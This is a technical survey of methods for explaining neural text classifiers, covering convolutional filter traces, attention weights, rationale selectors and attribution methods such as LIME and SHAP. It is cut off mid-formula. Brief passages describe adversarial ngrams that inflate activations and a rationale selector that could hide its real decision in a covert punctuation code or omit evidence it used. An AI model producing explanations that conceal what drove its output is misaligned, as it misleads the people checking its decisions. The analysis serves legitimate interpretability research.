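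*Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification* (Madasu and Rao, 2019) challenges the assumption that high scores matter most. Madasu and Rao changed the pooling to keep each filter's second-highest score, third-highest score and so on instead of the highest. Accuracy went up and down without a pattern, and they concluded that the size of a score has no apparent relation to its importance. This is weak evidence against the thresholds, because they probably trained a new network for each kind of pooling, which would let the filters adapt to whichever score the pooling kept. The result would then show that a network can learn to work without the highest score, but an explanation has to show how one particular network, trained with max-pooling, uses that score.

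*Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules* (2019) goes further than thresholds and reduces each filter to a yes-or-no rule. It takes the words with the highest slot scores for each position in the filter and treats max-pooling as a test of whether the text contains a matching combination. With filters one word wide, the rules were nearly as accurate as the network (83.0% against 83.4%). With filters three words wide, the network's accuracy rose to 87.2% while the rules' accuracy fell to 81.8%. So for longer ngrams, knowing whether a combination of top-scoring words is present is not enough to match the network's accuracy, perhaps partly because real text rarely contains such combinations.

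### Why real ngrams fall short of a filter's maximum

Jacovi and colleagues compared the highest-scoring ngrams in their corpus with the highest-scoring ngrams that could be built from the vocabulary, which are easy to find by taking the word with the highest slot score in each position. In their model trained on product reviews, the best real ngram scored 30% less than the best possible one, averaged over all filters. For one filter, the best real ngram was "still working perfect", which scored 6.42, while "saves delight invaluable" would score 9.0.

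Some of this gap arises because training never penalises a high slot score for a word that doesn't occur next to other high-scoring words, so the score can be more or less arbitrary. For example, "crt" (a type of screen) has one of the highest slot scores in the first position of the same filter, although none of the filter's top ngrams contains it. Jacovi and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit this by inserting a few nonsense ngrams that push activations far beyond their normal range, but they left that for future work.

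They also proposed that a single filter detects several different patterns, each of which relies on different positions. To check, they took the ngrams that pass a filter's threshold and grouped them by their slot scores, using a clustering algorithm called Mean Shift, which does not need the number of groups in advance. For one positive filter in a model of business reviews from Yelp, it found two groups:

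| Group | Share of ngrams | Average slot scores | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 0.75, 1.97, 2.79 | "was super intriguing", "also well worth" |
| 2 | 17% | 2.87, 2.17, 0.12 | "go wrong pairing", "go wrong when" |

The larger group consists mostly of ngrams that combine a filler word, an intensifier and a word of praise. "Go wrong when" is also listed as positive evidence, because Yelp reviewers nearly always use "go wrong" in phrases like "can't go wrong". The filter is only three words wide and scores "go" highly in the first position and "wrong" in the second, so the negation is outside the ngram. It would give "go wrong when" the same score in "things go wrong when they are busy".

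The groups are most useful to a reader of a single explanation in such cases. A display could show other members of the group next to "go wrong when", with a few reviews they came from, so that the odd item would make sense. The groups won't always be this clear, and Jacovi and colleagues warn users in their documentation that clustering is not an exact science.

### Words that disqualify an ngram

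The gap may have another cause, which is that some positions serve to rule words out. Here are the slot scores that one filter in the product-review model gives to five similar ngrams:

| Ngram | Slot scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| is surprisingly good | 2.30 + 4.32 + 2.80 | 9.42 |
| is probably good | 2.30 − 1.66 + 2.80 | 3.44 |
| is no good | 2.30 − 1.88 + 2.80 | 3.22 |
| is only good | 2.30 − 2.82 + 2.80 | 2.28 |
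| is not good | 2.30 − 3.40 + 2.80 | 1.70 |

Changing the middle word moves the total from far above the threshold to far below it, while "is" and "good" keep their scores. Jacovi and colleagues call the low-scoring versions negative ngrams. To find them, they start from a filter's top-scoring ngrams and search the corpus for ngrams that differ by only one or a few words but fall below the threshold.

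An ngram can fall below the threshold because it lacks a high-scoring word or because it contains a word with a strongly negative score. To tell these cases apart, Jacovi and colleagues leave out as many negative slot scores as there are changed words and check whether the ngram would then pass. They don't give this filter's threshold, but they count "not very satisfied", which scores 4.66, as below it, so suppose the threshold is 5. Without the −3.40 for "not", "is not good" would score 5.10 and pass, so "not" kept it below the threshold. "'m really upset" scores 3.31, including −1.14 for "upset". Without that word it would score 4.45 and still fail, mainly because it lacks a word like "pleased", which adds 5.05.

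An ordinary trace lacks this information. "Is not good" will rarely win max-pooling for a filter that responds to praise, so it usually won't appear in the list, and a reader who sees "good" in the review may wonder why it didn't count. Marking the negative ngrams shows why. In the negative product review, the winning ngram for one positive filter was "overall a bad", with slot scores of 2.53, 1.40 and −1.16. If the filter's threshold is between 2.77 and 3.93, "bad" kept this ngram from counting as positive evidence.

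A negative ngram is different from counter-evidence. For this filter, "is not good" fails to support the positive class, but it doesn't support the negative class either. If a negative label depends on the phrase, some negative filter must also respond to it. The code that Jacovi and colleagues released does not find negative ngrams, so anyone who wants to display them will have to write that part.

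Madasu and Rao trained convolutional networks on the same film-review sentences with the words in random order, and accuracy was only slightly lower than with the correct order. The difference shrank as the filters became wider. Accuracy should have fallen more if the networks relied heavily on combinations like "is not good", so most of their decisions probably depend much more on which words occur than on their order. If so, many of the 3-grams in an explanation are one important word with two neighbours, and the slot scores show which word it is.

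### Networks with a hidden layer after pooling

This assumes that the activations go straight into a linear last layer. With another layer in between, a filter no longer has fixed output weights, so it has no class in the sense used above and its purity cannot be computed. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni developed two methods for such a network, which had 150 filters followed by a hidden layer of 150 units. Both methods still trace each activation back to its winning ngram, but they replace the part of the trace that relied on fixed output weights.

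Grad-CAM-Text, adapted from a method for image classifiers, uses the gradient. The effect of filter $j$ on class $k$ is

$$E_{kj} = \max\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial p_j},\, 0\right) p_j$$

The derivative measures how fast the logit of class $k$ would rise if the filter's activation rose slightly. Multiplying it by the activation accounts for how strongly the filter responded to this text. The maximum removes filters with a negative derivative, because $E_{kj}$ measures only evidence for the class. Keeping only the negative derivatives and dropping their minus signs gives the counter-evidence. In a network with a single linear layer, the derivative is the output weight $W_{kj}$, and $E_{kj}$ is the filter's ordinary contribution.

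With a hidden layer, the derivative depends on which hidden units are active for this text, so a filter's computed effect can be far from the change in the logit that removing its ngram would cause. Suppose two filters feed one hidden unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(p_1 + p_2 - 3)$, and the logit is twice the unit's output. If both activations are 2, the unit's output is 1 and the logit is 2. Both derivatives are 2, so each filter has an effect of 2 × 2 = 4. The effects and the constant term, −6, add up to the logit of 2, but setting either activation to zero switches the unit off and lowers the logit by only 2. If the activations were 1.4 and 1.5, the unit would be off and both effects would be zero, even though a slight increase in both activations would turn it on.

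The method then gives each word $w$ the effects of all the winning ngrams that contain it, where $N_j$ is the winning ngram of filter $j$:

$$E_{k,w} = \sum_{j:\, w \in N_j} E_{kj}$$

Finally, it adds up the word effects within each winning ngram and selects the ngrams with the highest sums, skipping any that overlap. This favours long ngrams because every word receives the full effect. A 4-gram that won for one filter with an effect of 1 gets a sum of 4, while a 2-gram with the same effect gets 2. Splitting the effect among the words by slot scores would avoid this.

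Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni show the result for a review of kitchen tongs titled "OK but not what I wanted", which the network classified as positive with a probability of 0.514. The top evidence was "comfortably in my hand", and the top counter-evidence was "not what I wanted". The reviewer had complained that the handles "didn't fit comfortably in my hand". The widest filters covered four words, so no filter that scored "comfortably in my hand" could also cover "didn't". The error may therefore be in the network rather than in the explanation.

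Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's other method replaces the layers after pooling with decision trees that imitate them. A decision tree reaches a label through a series of comparisons, such as whether the activation of filter 12 is above 0.25, and each result determines the next comparison. They trained one tree per class on the pooled activations, using the network's predictions as labels, and pruned the trees on validation data. They again assigned each filter a class, this time the one whose logit correlated most strongly with the filter's activation over the training data.

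To explain a prediction, the method follows the text through the tree for the predicted class. Whenever a comparison finds an activation above the threshold, the method adds its ngram to a list. The ngram counts as evidence if the filter's class is the predicted class and as counter-evidence otherwise. These thresholds differ from the earlier ones because they are chosen to make the tree reproduce the network's labels, and one filter can have several. An activation below the threshold adds nothing to the list, although the tree's answer may depend on that comparison just as much.

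All the trees imitated the networks with a macro-F1 above 80%. For the better of two networks trained on Amazon reviews, it was 85%, so on very roughly one review in seven, the comparisons in the tree led to a label that the network didn't give. The trees for that network had over 5,500 nodes and were up to 45 comparisons deep. For a network that sorted scientific abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics, 325 to 565 nodes were enough for a macro-F1 of 89%. A tree with thousands of nodes is too big to read as an explanation of the whole model, but a single path through it still gives a short list of ngrams, about two on average in one experiment.

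Later work kept the trace but scored the activations differently. *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (2020) treats the pooled activations as inputs to a smaller model and estimates each one's share of the output with SHAP, a method that averages the effect of adding an input over many combinations of the others. *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2021) attributes its use of max-pooling to Jacovi and colleagues. In the example with the hidden unit, SHAP would give each filter a share of 1 if absent activations are set to zero. These shares add up to the logit of 2 without a large constant term, which makes them easier to interpret than effects of 4 and 4.

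*Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* instead passes the output score backwards through the layers to the pooled activations, then sorts the ngrams into positive, negative, sufficient and necessary ones. This comes closer to showing which ngrams influenced a particular decision, because whether an ngram was sufficient or necessary for a label depends on the text being classified, not on averages over a dataset.

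There seems to be no replication of the threshold test from 2025 or 2026, and newer work on readable filters takes a different approach. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) restricts the filters during training so that they follow the form of patterns written by human experts. The filters contain all the network's learned parameters, and each filter can be read as a sequence of actions that must be present or absent. Such patterns are practical here because the network classifies records of students' actions in learning software, and the set of possible actions is small. They would be much harder to write for text with a vocabulary of many thousands of words.

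## Can a classifier be built to point to its own ngrams?

The methods so far take a network trained only for accuracy and work out afterwards which ngrams it used. A developer can instead build the choice of ngrams into the classification, so that the network outputs the chosen ngrams along with the label. One way is to give every ngram a weight, known as attention, and classify the weighted sum. Another is to have one network select a few words and a second classify the text from those words alone.

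### Attention over ngrams

Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, applied attention to hospital notes. Their network, CAML, assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to the summary of a patient's stay in intensive care. The summaries average about 1,500 words and 16 codes each, out of 8,921 possible codes. Human coders record the codes but not the passages that justify them, so anyone checking a code has to search the text.

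Max-pooling would reduce a summary to one set of activations for all the codes, although a pneumonia code and a fracture code depend on different passages. CAML pools separately for each code. Let $\mathbf{h}_n$ be the list of all the filters' scores for the ngram at position $n$, after a non-linear function. For each code $\ell$, training produces a second list of the same length, $\mathbf{u}_\ell$, and the softmax function turns the inner products into weights that sum to one:

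$$\alpha_{\ell,n} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}_\ell \cdot \mathbf{h}_n)}{\sum_m \exp(\mathbf{u}_\ell \cdot \mathbf{h}_m)}$$

CAML then forms a weighted sum of the ngrams' lists and passes it to a linear last layer and a sigmoid, which gives the probability of the code:

$$\mathbf{v}_\ell = \sum_n \alpha_{\ell,n}\,\mathbf{h}_n, \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\beta}_\ell \cdot \mathbf{v}_\ell + b_\ell)$$

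The explanation for a code is the ngram with the highest weight $\alpha_{\ell,n}$.

On the full set of codes, this design did not reduce accuracy. CAML's micro-F1 (an accuracy measure that pools the decisions about all codes) was 0.539, compared with 0.419 for a network with max-pooling. When Mullenbach and colleagues used only the 50 most common codes, the max-pooling network scored slightly higher, at 0.625 against 0.614.

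The highest weight is only part of what determines an ngram's influence. Because the last layer is linear, the logit splits into one term per ngram:

$$z_\ell = \sum_n \alpha_{\ell,n}\, s_{\ell,n} + b_\ell, \qquad s_{\ell,n} = \boldsymbol{\beta}_\ell \cdot \mathbf{h}_n$$

Here $s_{\ell,n}$ is the logit that the code would get, apart from the constant $b_\ell$, if this ngram had all the weight. An invented text with three ngrams shows how far the weight and the contribution can differ:

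| Ngram | Weight | Score $s$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 4.0 | +1.2 |
| C | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |

CAML would display A, although B contributes four times as much to the logit of 1.4. Without A, the remaining weights would grow to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they still sum to one, and the logit would rise to 2.75, so the displayed ngram lowers the logit. Training probably makes such cases uncommon, since a high weight on an ngram with a low score adds little to the logit of a correct code. But sorting the ngrams by contribution would be just as easy as sorting them by weight, and CAML would then display B.

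### The physician's ratings

Mullenbach and colleagues asked a physician to judge explanations for 100 randomly chosen code predictions. For each code, the physician saw snippets from four systems, without the systems' names, and selected every snippet that adequately explained the code. The physician could also mark a snippet as highly informative. Each snippet was a 4-gram with five words of context on either side.

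| How the system chose the 4-gram | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression on single words | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network with max-pooling | 36 | 13 |

These counts measure how informative the snippets were to a physician, not how faithful they were to a classifier. The description method makes this obvious because it doesn't use a classifier at all. It picks the 4-gram whose words best match the official description of the code, and it did about as well as CAML. (It had some help, because Mullenbach and colleagues excluded cases in which no 4-gram matched the description, about 12% of those in the test set.)

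For the code "Systolic heart failure, unspecified", CAML selected a passage about a leaking heart valve, which the physician didn't accept. The logistic regression selected a passage that mentions "systolic dysfunction", which the physician marked as highly informative. If the two conditions often occur together in the training data, CAML may well have based the code on the valve problem, and the rejected passage would then be a faithful explanation of its decision.

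The comparison is also a poor test of the trace described earlier for max-pooling. Mullenbach and colleagues ranked each winning ngram by the sum of the output weights of the filters it won, without multiplying those weights by the activations. An ngram that barely activated a heavily weighted filter could therefore rank first. And with one physician and 100 codes, the differences among the top three systems could easily be due to chance.

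CAML's filters were ten words wide because that width gave the best accuracy, but for the evaluation Mullenbach and colleagues chose 4-grams, which they considered closer to what a person would mark. They don't say whether they got the 4-grams by retraining the network with narrower filters or by cutting down the ten-word spans.

Hu and Teng (2021), in *An Explainable CNN Approach for Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Text*, kept CAML's attention but used many more filters. They reasoned that each filter would then respond to one kind of snippet, such as "large mucus plug" and "big mucus plug", so the activations would be readable too. More filters probably help, but they don't guarantee that each one responds to only one kind of snippet. Jacovi and colleagues had found a filter that responded both to phrases like "also well worth" and to "go wrong when".

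### The dispute over attention weights

CAML was one of many systems whose developers presented attention as a source of explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) questioned this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They argued that if attention weights explained the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks, which process a text word by word in both directions, so the vector at each position can depend on every word in the text.

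They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. On film reviews, the rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) between attention and gradients was 0.37, and between attention and leaving words out it was about 0.3. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the recurrent vectors. The vector at "waste" contains information from other words, so a high weight on it is not quite a high weight on the word "waste". *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) later also found that, in all its models, attention tracked the importance of the internal vectors better than the importance of the words.

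Jain and Wallace then kept each text's vectors fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output, even when one word had most of the weight. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights pointed to "waste" and the new ones to "was", yet the output stayed at 0.01. They found many such cases in every dataset. The main exception was patients with diabetes in a set of hospital records, where a few words nearly determine the label and moving the weight away from them changed the prediction.

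Alternative weights are easy to find because the formula for CAML's logit gives the same result for many sets of weights. If three ngrams have scores of 4, 2 and 0, putting all the weight on the second gives 2, and so does splitting the weight evenly between the other two. The film reviews averaged 179 words, so the search could adjust about 179 weights while keeping only the logit fixed.

Jain and Wallace's main experiments did not use convolutional networks like CAML, but Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) included one in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*. They used hospital notes, many from the same database as CAML's, to predict outcomes such as readmission and death. In most cases they could again change the attention weights without changing the prediction. Information from distant words can't explain this result for the convolutional network, because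 its filters covered at most seven words.

Jain and colleagues also replaced a recurrent network's learned attention weights with weights derived from the word coefficients of a logistic regression. For predicting death within a year, the AUC (the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, while a network without attention reached 0.74. So attention helped a lot, but quite different weights helped almost as much. They concluded that treating the weights as explanations was unwarranted. The network is similar enough to CAML for this result to be worrying, though it isn't a direct test, since CAML computes separate weights for thousands of codes.

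Wiegreffe, who had also worked on CAML, and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that a trained part of the network computes the attention weights, whereas Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text. Jain and Wallace's experiment showed that other weights could give about the same prediction, but not that a trained network would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer one explanation without being the only one.

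Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention. On one news dataset, a network with its attention weights frozen at equal values had an F1 of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned weights. Changing weights that a network doesn't need will have little effect, so they dropped the two news datasets. They also trained networks from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights normally vary. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed so much between runs that Jain and Wallace's altered weights looked less unusual.

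They then tried to train an adversary, a complete network that makes the same predictions as the original but computes different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\boldsymbol{\alpha}_a \,\|\, \boldsymbol{\alpha}_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original network. TVD measures the difference between their predictions, KL measures the difference between their weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second difference counts. This is harder than Jain and Wallace's search because one set of parameters has to work for every text. It still succeeded, though the weights were less extreme. On film reviews, one adversary had an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Its weights differed from the original ones by 0.405 on average, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69.

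Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, its F1 was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an adversary's. They took this as evidence that the original weights contain meaningful information about the words. That seems right, but the scores are evidence only that the weights mark words useful for the task. As with the physician's ratings, they don't show whether the network that produced the weights relied on those words.

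The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both found that networks can make the same predictions with quite different attention weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should concern anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. The two sides mostly differ on whether an explanation has to be unique. Requiring uniqueness seems too strict, since a review may contain several phrases that would each justify its label. But a reader who sees one highlighted phrase will usually assume that the label depended on it, and attention weights alone don't support that assumption.

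Later work has mostly weakened the case for raw weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a method that trains networks to put little weight on certain words while still relying on them. It questions using attention as an explanation when other methods directly estimate how the input affects the output. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) recounts an experiment in which multiplying each weight by its gradient ranked words better than the weight alone. For CAML, the gradient of the logit with respect to an ngram's weight is the score $s_{\ell,n}$, so this product is the contribution in the invented example.

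Some of the disagreement is about which tasks and networks to consider. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites an argument that the usefulness of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. It also notes that both sides in 2019 relied mainly on experiments rather than mathematical analysis.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured attention in a language model told not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, its attention to the word's mention in the instruction averaged 0.011 when it went on to use the word and 0.012 when it didn't. The paper cautions that attention weights show where information is routed, not whether the model uses it. That is probably the safest way to read a classifier's attention weights too, unless someone has tested them on that classifier.

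### Selecting words before classifying

Attention gives every ngram at least a little weight, so the prediction always depends on the whole text. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, prevented this by splitting the model into two networks. A selector takes the full text and marks each word $t$ with $z_t = 1$ (keep) or $z_t = 0$ (discard). A classifier then makes its prediction from the kept words only. The kept words are the rationale, and nobody has to annotate rationales for training. The two networks train together to minimise

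$$\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\mathbf{z}) - \mathbf{y}\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes every word kept, and the third penalizes every switch between keeping and discarding, which favours unbroken ngrams. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$ when they evaluated rationales. The penalty for keeping a 3-gram from the middle of a text is then $3\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2 = 7\lambda_1$, while the penalty for keeping three separate words is $3\lambda_1 + 6\lambda_2 = 15\lambda_1$.

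Training is difficult because each word is either selected or left out, and gradients can't pass through that choice. Lei and colleagues sample selections and estimate the gradient from the results. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists the difficulty of training both networks together from the labels alone as a drawback of the design.

Lei and colleagues tested this approach on beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. In one review with five stars for appearance, the rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". They checked the rationales on 994 reviews whose sentences people had marked by topic. For appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention model that selected a similar share of the text. For palate, the figures were 80% and 65%. Even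 when the selector kept few words, the error was close to that of the best network given the full text.

The classifier can be a convolutional network, as in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018), which uses filters three, five and seven words wide. That paper replaces discarded words with zeros instead of removing them, so the selection doesn't create new ngrams by joining distant words. A developer could then trace the winning ngrams inside the rationale.

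Unlike attention, this design guarantees that changes to the discarded words can't affect the prediction if the selection stays the same, because the classifier receives only the selected words. But the selector receives the discarded words too, and changing one can change the selection and with it the label. So the rationale doesn't include everything that influenced the decision, even though it includes all of the classifier's input.

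In the worst case, the selector classifies the review itself and encodes the result in the text it keeps. For example, it could keep the first full stop of every positive review and the first comma of every negative one. The classifier would quickly learn this code because the two networks train together. Nothing in the training objective rules this out. The predictions could be accurate, and the penalties would favour a single punctuation mark over a sensible phrase because it is shorter. The punctuation mark would determine the classifier's output, but a reader could not learn from it why the review was positive.

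The beer results are some evidence against such an obvious code, because punctuation chosen without regard to topic would not fall in the right sentences so often. But they don't rule out a subtler problem. Suppose a review praises a beer's colour and complains about its foam. The selector could compute a high rating from both and keep only the praise. The rationale would look excellent, but it would omit the complaint, which the model had already used in reaching the rating.

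*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) notes that Lei and colleagues' design gives no rationale for the other class. One alternative it tests is to train a classifier on full texts, freeze it, and then train one selector for each class. This also prevents the classifier and selectors from developing a shared code, because the classifier's weights no longer change. However, the classifier's ordinary predictions still come from the full text, so there is no longer a guarantee that discarded words had no effect on them. Many later systems kept joint training, and *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) still describes it as the typical framework.

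### Recent models trained for interpretability

The readable filters for student records from 2025 avoid the problem of a hidden code, but they need a small vocabulary. Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from Guide Labs, is a much larger attempt. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) placed a layer of named concepts between the transformer and the final output layer. They trained a program to label text with over 33,000 concepts and used its labels for more than a trillion tokens as additional training targets. Each concept adds a term to the logit, so its contribution is exact, as with the filters in a convolutional network. Information that fits none of the named concepts goes through a separate, unlabeled part of the layer.

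Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. That difference in training presumably explains some of the gap, so the gap doesn't show how much performance is lost to interpretability. Their comparison of models with and without the concept layer is more useful. Over a thousandfold range of training computation, the layer reduced efficiency slightly, and the loss didn't grow with scale. These are the company's own results, and they concern a model that generates text, so the loss for a classifier could be different.

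The exact sum also covers only the step from concepts to output. The words pass through a transformer before they reach the concept layer, so Steerling masks words to estimate which ones mattered. It was trained to fill in masked words, so masked text is a normal input for it, whereas deleting a word from an ordinary classifier's input can produce text unlike anything in its training data.

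## How are words scored when the network cannot be read directly?

Tracing works in a convolutional network because each activation comes from a single ngram and a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. Neither is true of a transformer. It starts with one vector per token, but every layer replaces that vector with a mixture of vectors from the whole text. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, write out this calculation before proposing a way to explain its result. For the token at position $i$ in a text of $T$ tokens, one attention head computes

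$$\tilde{\mathbf{a}}_i = \sum_{m=1}^{T} \alpha_{im}\, V(\mathbf{a}_m)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_m$ is the vector of token $m$ from the previous layer, $V$ is a learned transformation, and the weights $\alpha_{im}$ sum to one. The layer combines the outputs of all its heads, adds the token's previous vector and applies further weights. After one layer, the vectors at "not" and "good" in "not good" therefore each contain information from the other word.

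The base version of BERT repeats this 12 times. In a text of 20 tokens, information from one word can pass through any of the 20 positions after each of the first 11 layers, so it has 20¹¹, or about 200 trillion, routes to a final vector. The weights also depend on the text, so removing one word changes the routes of all the others. Classifiers built on BERT usually compute the logits from the final vector of a marker they insert before the first word, so following an activation back to its position may not lead to a word.

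Researchers therefore estimate each word's score, either by running the classifier on altered texts or by passing gradients or scores back through its layers. The main methods date from 2015 to 2017, before transformers were common. They give different scores even for the invented two-word text from earlier, where the logit is −1.7 for "not good", 1.5 for "good", −0.2 for "not" and 0 for an empty text.

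### Scores from altered texts

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes each word in turn and records how far the output falls. It needs one run for the full text and one for each word. Its scores for the earlier example are −1.5 for "good" and −3.2 for "not". Each score is the effect of deleting only that word, so the method misses redundant evidence, such as two phrases that would each justify the label alone.

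LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, deletes many words at once. It creates perhaps several hundred copies of the text, each with a different random set of words missing, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear model to the outputs. If $z_i$ is 1 when word $i$ is present in a copy and 0 when it is missing, and $v(\mathbf{z})$ is the classifier's output on that copy, LIME finds the scores $\phi_i$ that minimise

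$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \pi(\mathbf{z}^{(n)}) \left( v(\mathbf{z}^{(n)}) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i^{(n)} \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i \phi_i^2$$

The weight $\pi$ is larger for copies that are closer to the full text, and the last term keeps the scores small. LIME's score for a word is its coefficient in the best linear approximation of the classifier near this text. The scores depend on these weights. In the example, if all four versions have equal weight and there is no penalty on large scores, "good" gets 0 and "not" gets −1.7. If the empty text has no weight because it is too far from the original, the scores are −1.5 and −3.2, the same as for leave-one-out.

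Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. Here the words are the players and the classifier's output is the payoff. Suppose someone adds the words to an empty text in random order and records how much the output changes when each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

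$N$ is the set of all $M$ words, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ are added before word $i$ in a random order. "Good" raises the logit by 1.5 if it is added first and lowers it by 1.5 if it is added after "not", so its Shapley value is 0. "Not" lowers the logit by 0.2 if it is added first and by 3.2 if it is added after "good", so its value is −1.7. The values always add up to the output for the full text minus the output for the empty text, a property called completeness.

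Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the classifier on every subset of the words, which is over a million runs for a 20-word text. KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, samples subsets and fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does. It chooses the weights so that the model's coefficients equal the Shapley values when every subset is included. Subsets that contain nearly all or almost none of the words get the highest weights.

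*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) applied these methods to open models of the same type as Jev, which return probabilities without generating an answer. Some tests used an instruction with a planted rule, such as labeling a routine medical note "immediate" if it contained either of two code words. In the 28 cases where a model followed such a rule, KernelSHAP's top two words were always the code words. The share was 89% for LIME and 71% for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out did worse because deleting one code word left the other to trigger the rule. When the rule required both code words, all three methods found them almost every time.

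KernelSHAP with 512 subsets took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds per text on the faster models. Delaunay estimates that a general language model would need about 15 seconds if it returned the probabilities of a single token, and 4 to 41 minutes if it had to generate a full answer for every altered text.

KernelSHAP's ranking of the words can still change when more than 512 subsets are used. On ten texts, Delaunay compared its rankings from smaller numbers of subsets with its ranking from 1,024. When the classifier chose among several labels, the rank correlation was 0.67 with 128 subsets and 0.84 with 512, and LIME's was lower in both cases. Anyone who reports such a ranking should probably repeat the calculation with different random subsets and ignore differences that don't persist.

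### What it means to remove a word

All these methods need the classifier's output for a text with some words absent, but a classifier has no standard input for an absent word. One can delete the word, which puts its neighbours next to each other, or replace it with a mask symbol, which keeps the positions but may be a symbol the model had little training on. Delaunay tried both on randomly chosen words, and in all four comparisons masking lowered the probability of the predicted label more than deletion did. On one set of sentence pairs, the average fall was 0.30 with masking and 0.20 with deletion. Part of a word's score can therefore come from the symbol that replaced it.

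Another option is to fill the gap with other words. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write fluent replacements, so the classifier never has to process broken text. On film-review sentences, it ranked the words better than a method that paraphrases the text freely, which changes too many things at once (an ROC-AUC of 0.68 against 0.44, where random order gives 0.5). But even LIME-LLM's controlled replacements often change a whole phrase to keep the sentence fluent, which spreads the importance over the phrase and makes single-word scores less precise.

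The choice of replacement also affects how much credit correlated words receive. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes replacing an absent word with a reference value from averaging over the words likely to fill the gap, given the words that remain. The two methods agree only if the words are statistically independent, which they never are in real text. Suppose a classifier responds to "San" and ignores "Francisco". Deleting words gives all the credit to "San". Filling the gap with likely words splits the credit equally, because "Francisco" alone is enough to restore "San". These equal scores fairly describe what the text reveals about the label, but they credit a word that the classifier doesn't use.

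Word scores can measure changes in either the probability or the logit. When the probability is near 0 or 1, evidence hardly changes it. In Delaunay's illustration, removing one of two redundant symptoms lowers the logit substantially, from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. KernelSHAP can use logits without additional runs, because they can be calculated from the probabilities. If a service rounds its probabilities, however, logits calculated from probabilities near 0 and 1 will be inaccurate.

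### Scores from gradients

Someone with access to the model's weights can score words without removing any. Multiplying the gradient of the logit by a word's vector gives a score that is exact for a linear model. In the "not good" example, if each word's input is 1 when present and 0 when absent, the unit that detects the combination can compute ReLU(sum of inputs − 1). The gradient for the full text then gives −1.5 for "good" and −3.2 for "not", the same as leave-one-out.

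In a larger network, a gradient at one point can be misleading because units may have reached a flat region. Integrated gradients average over a path from a baseline input $\mathbf{x}'$, such as a text of zero vectors, to the actual input $\mathbf{x}$. For input number $j$, the score is

$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\mathbf{x}' + t(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}'))}{\partial x_j}\, dt$$

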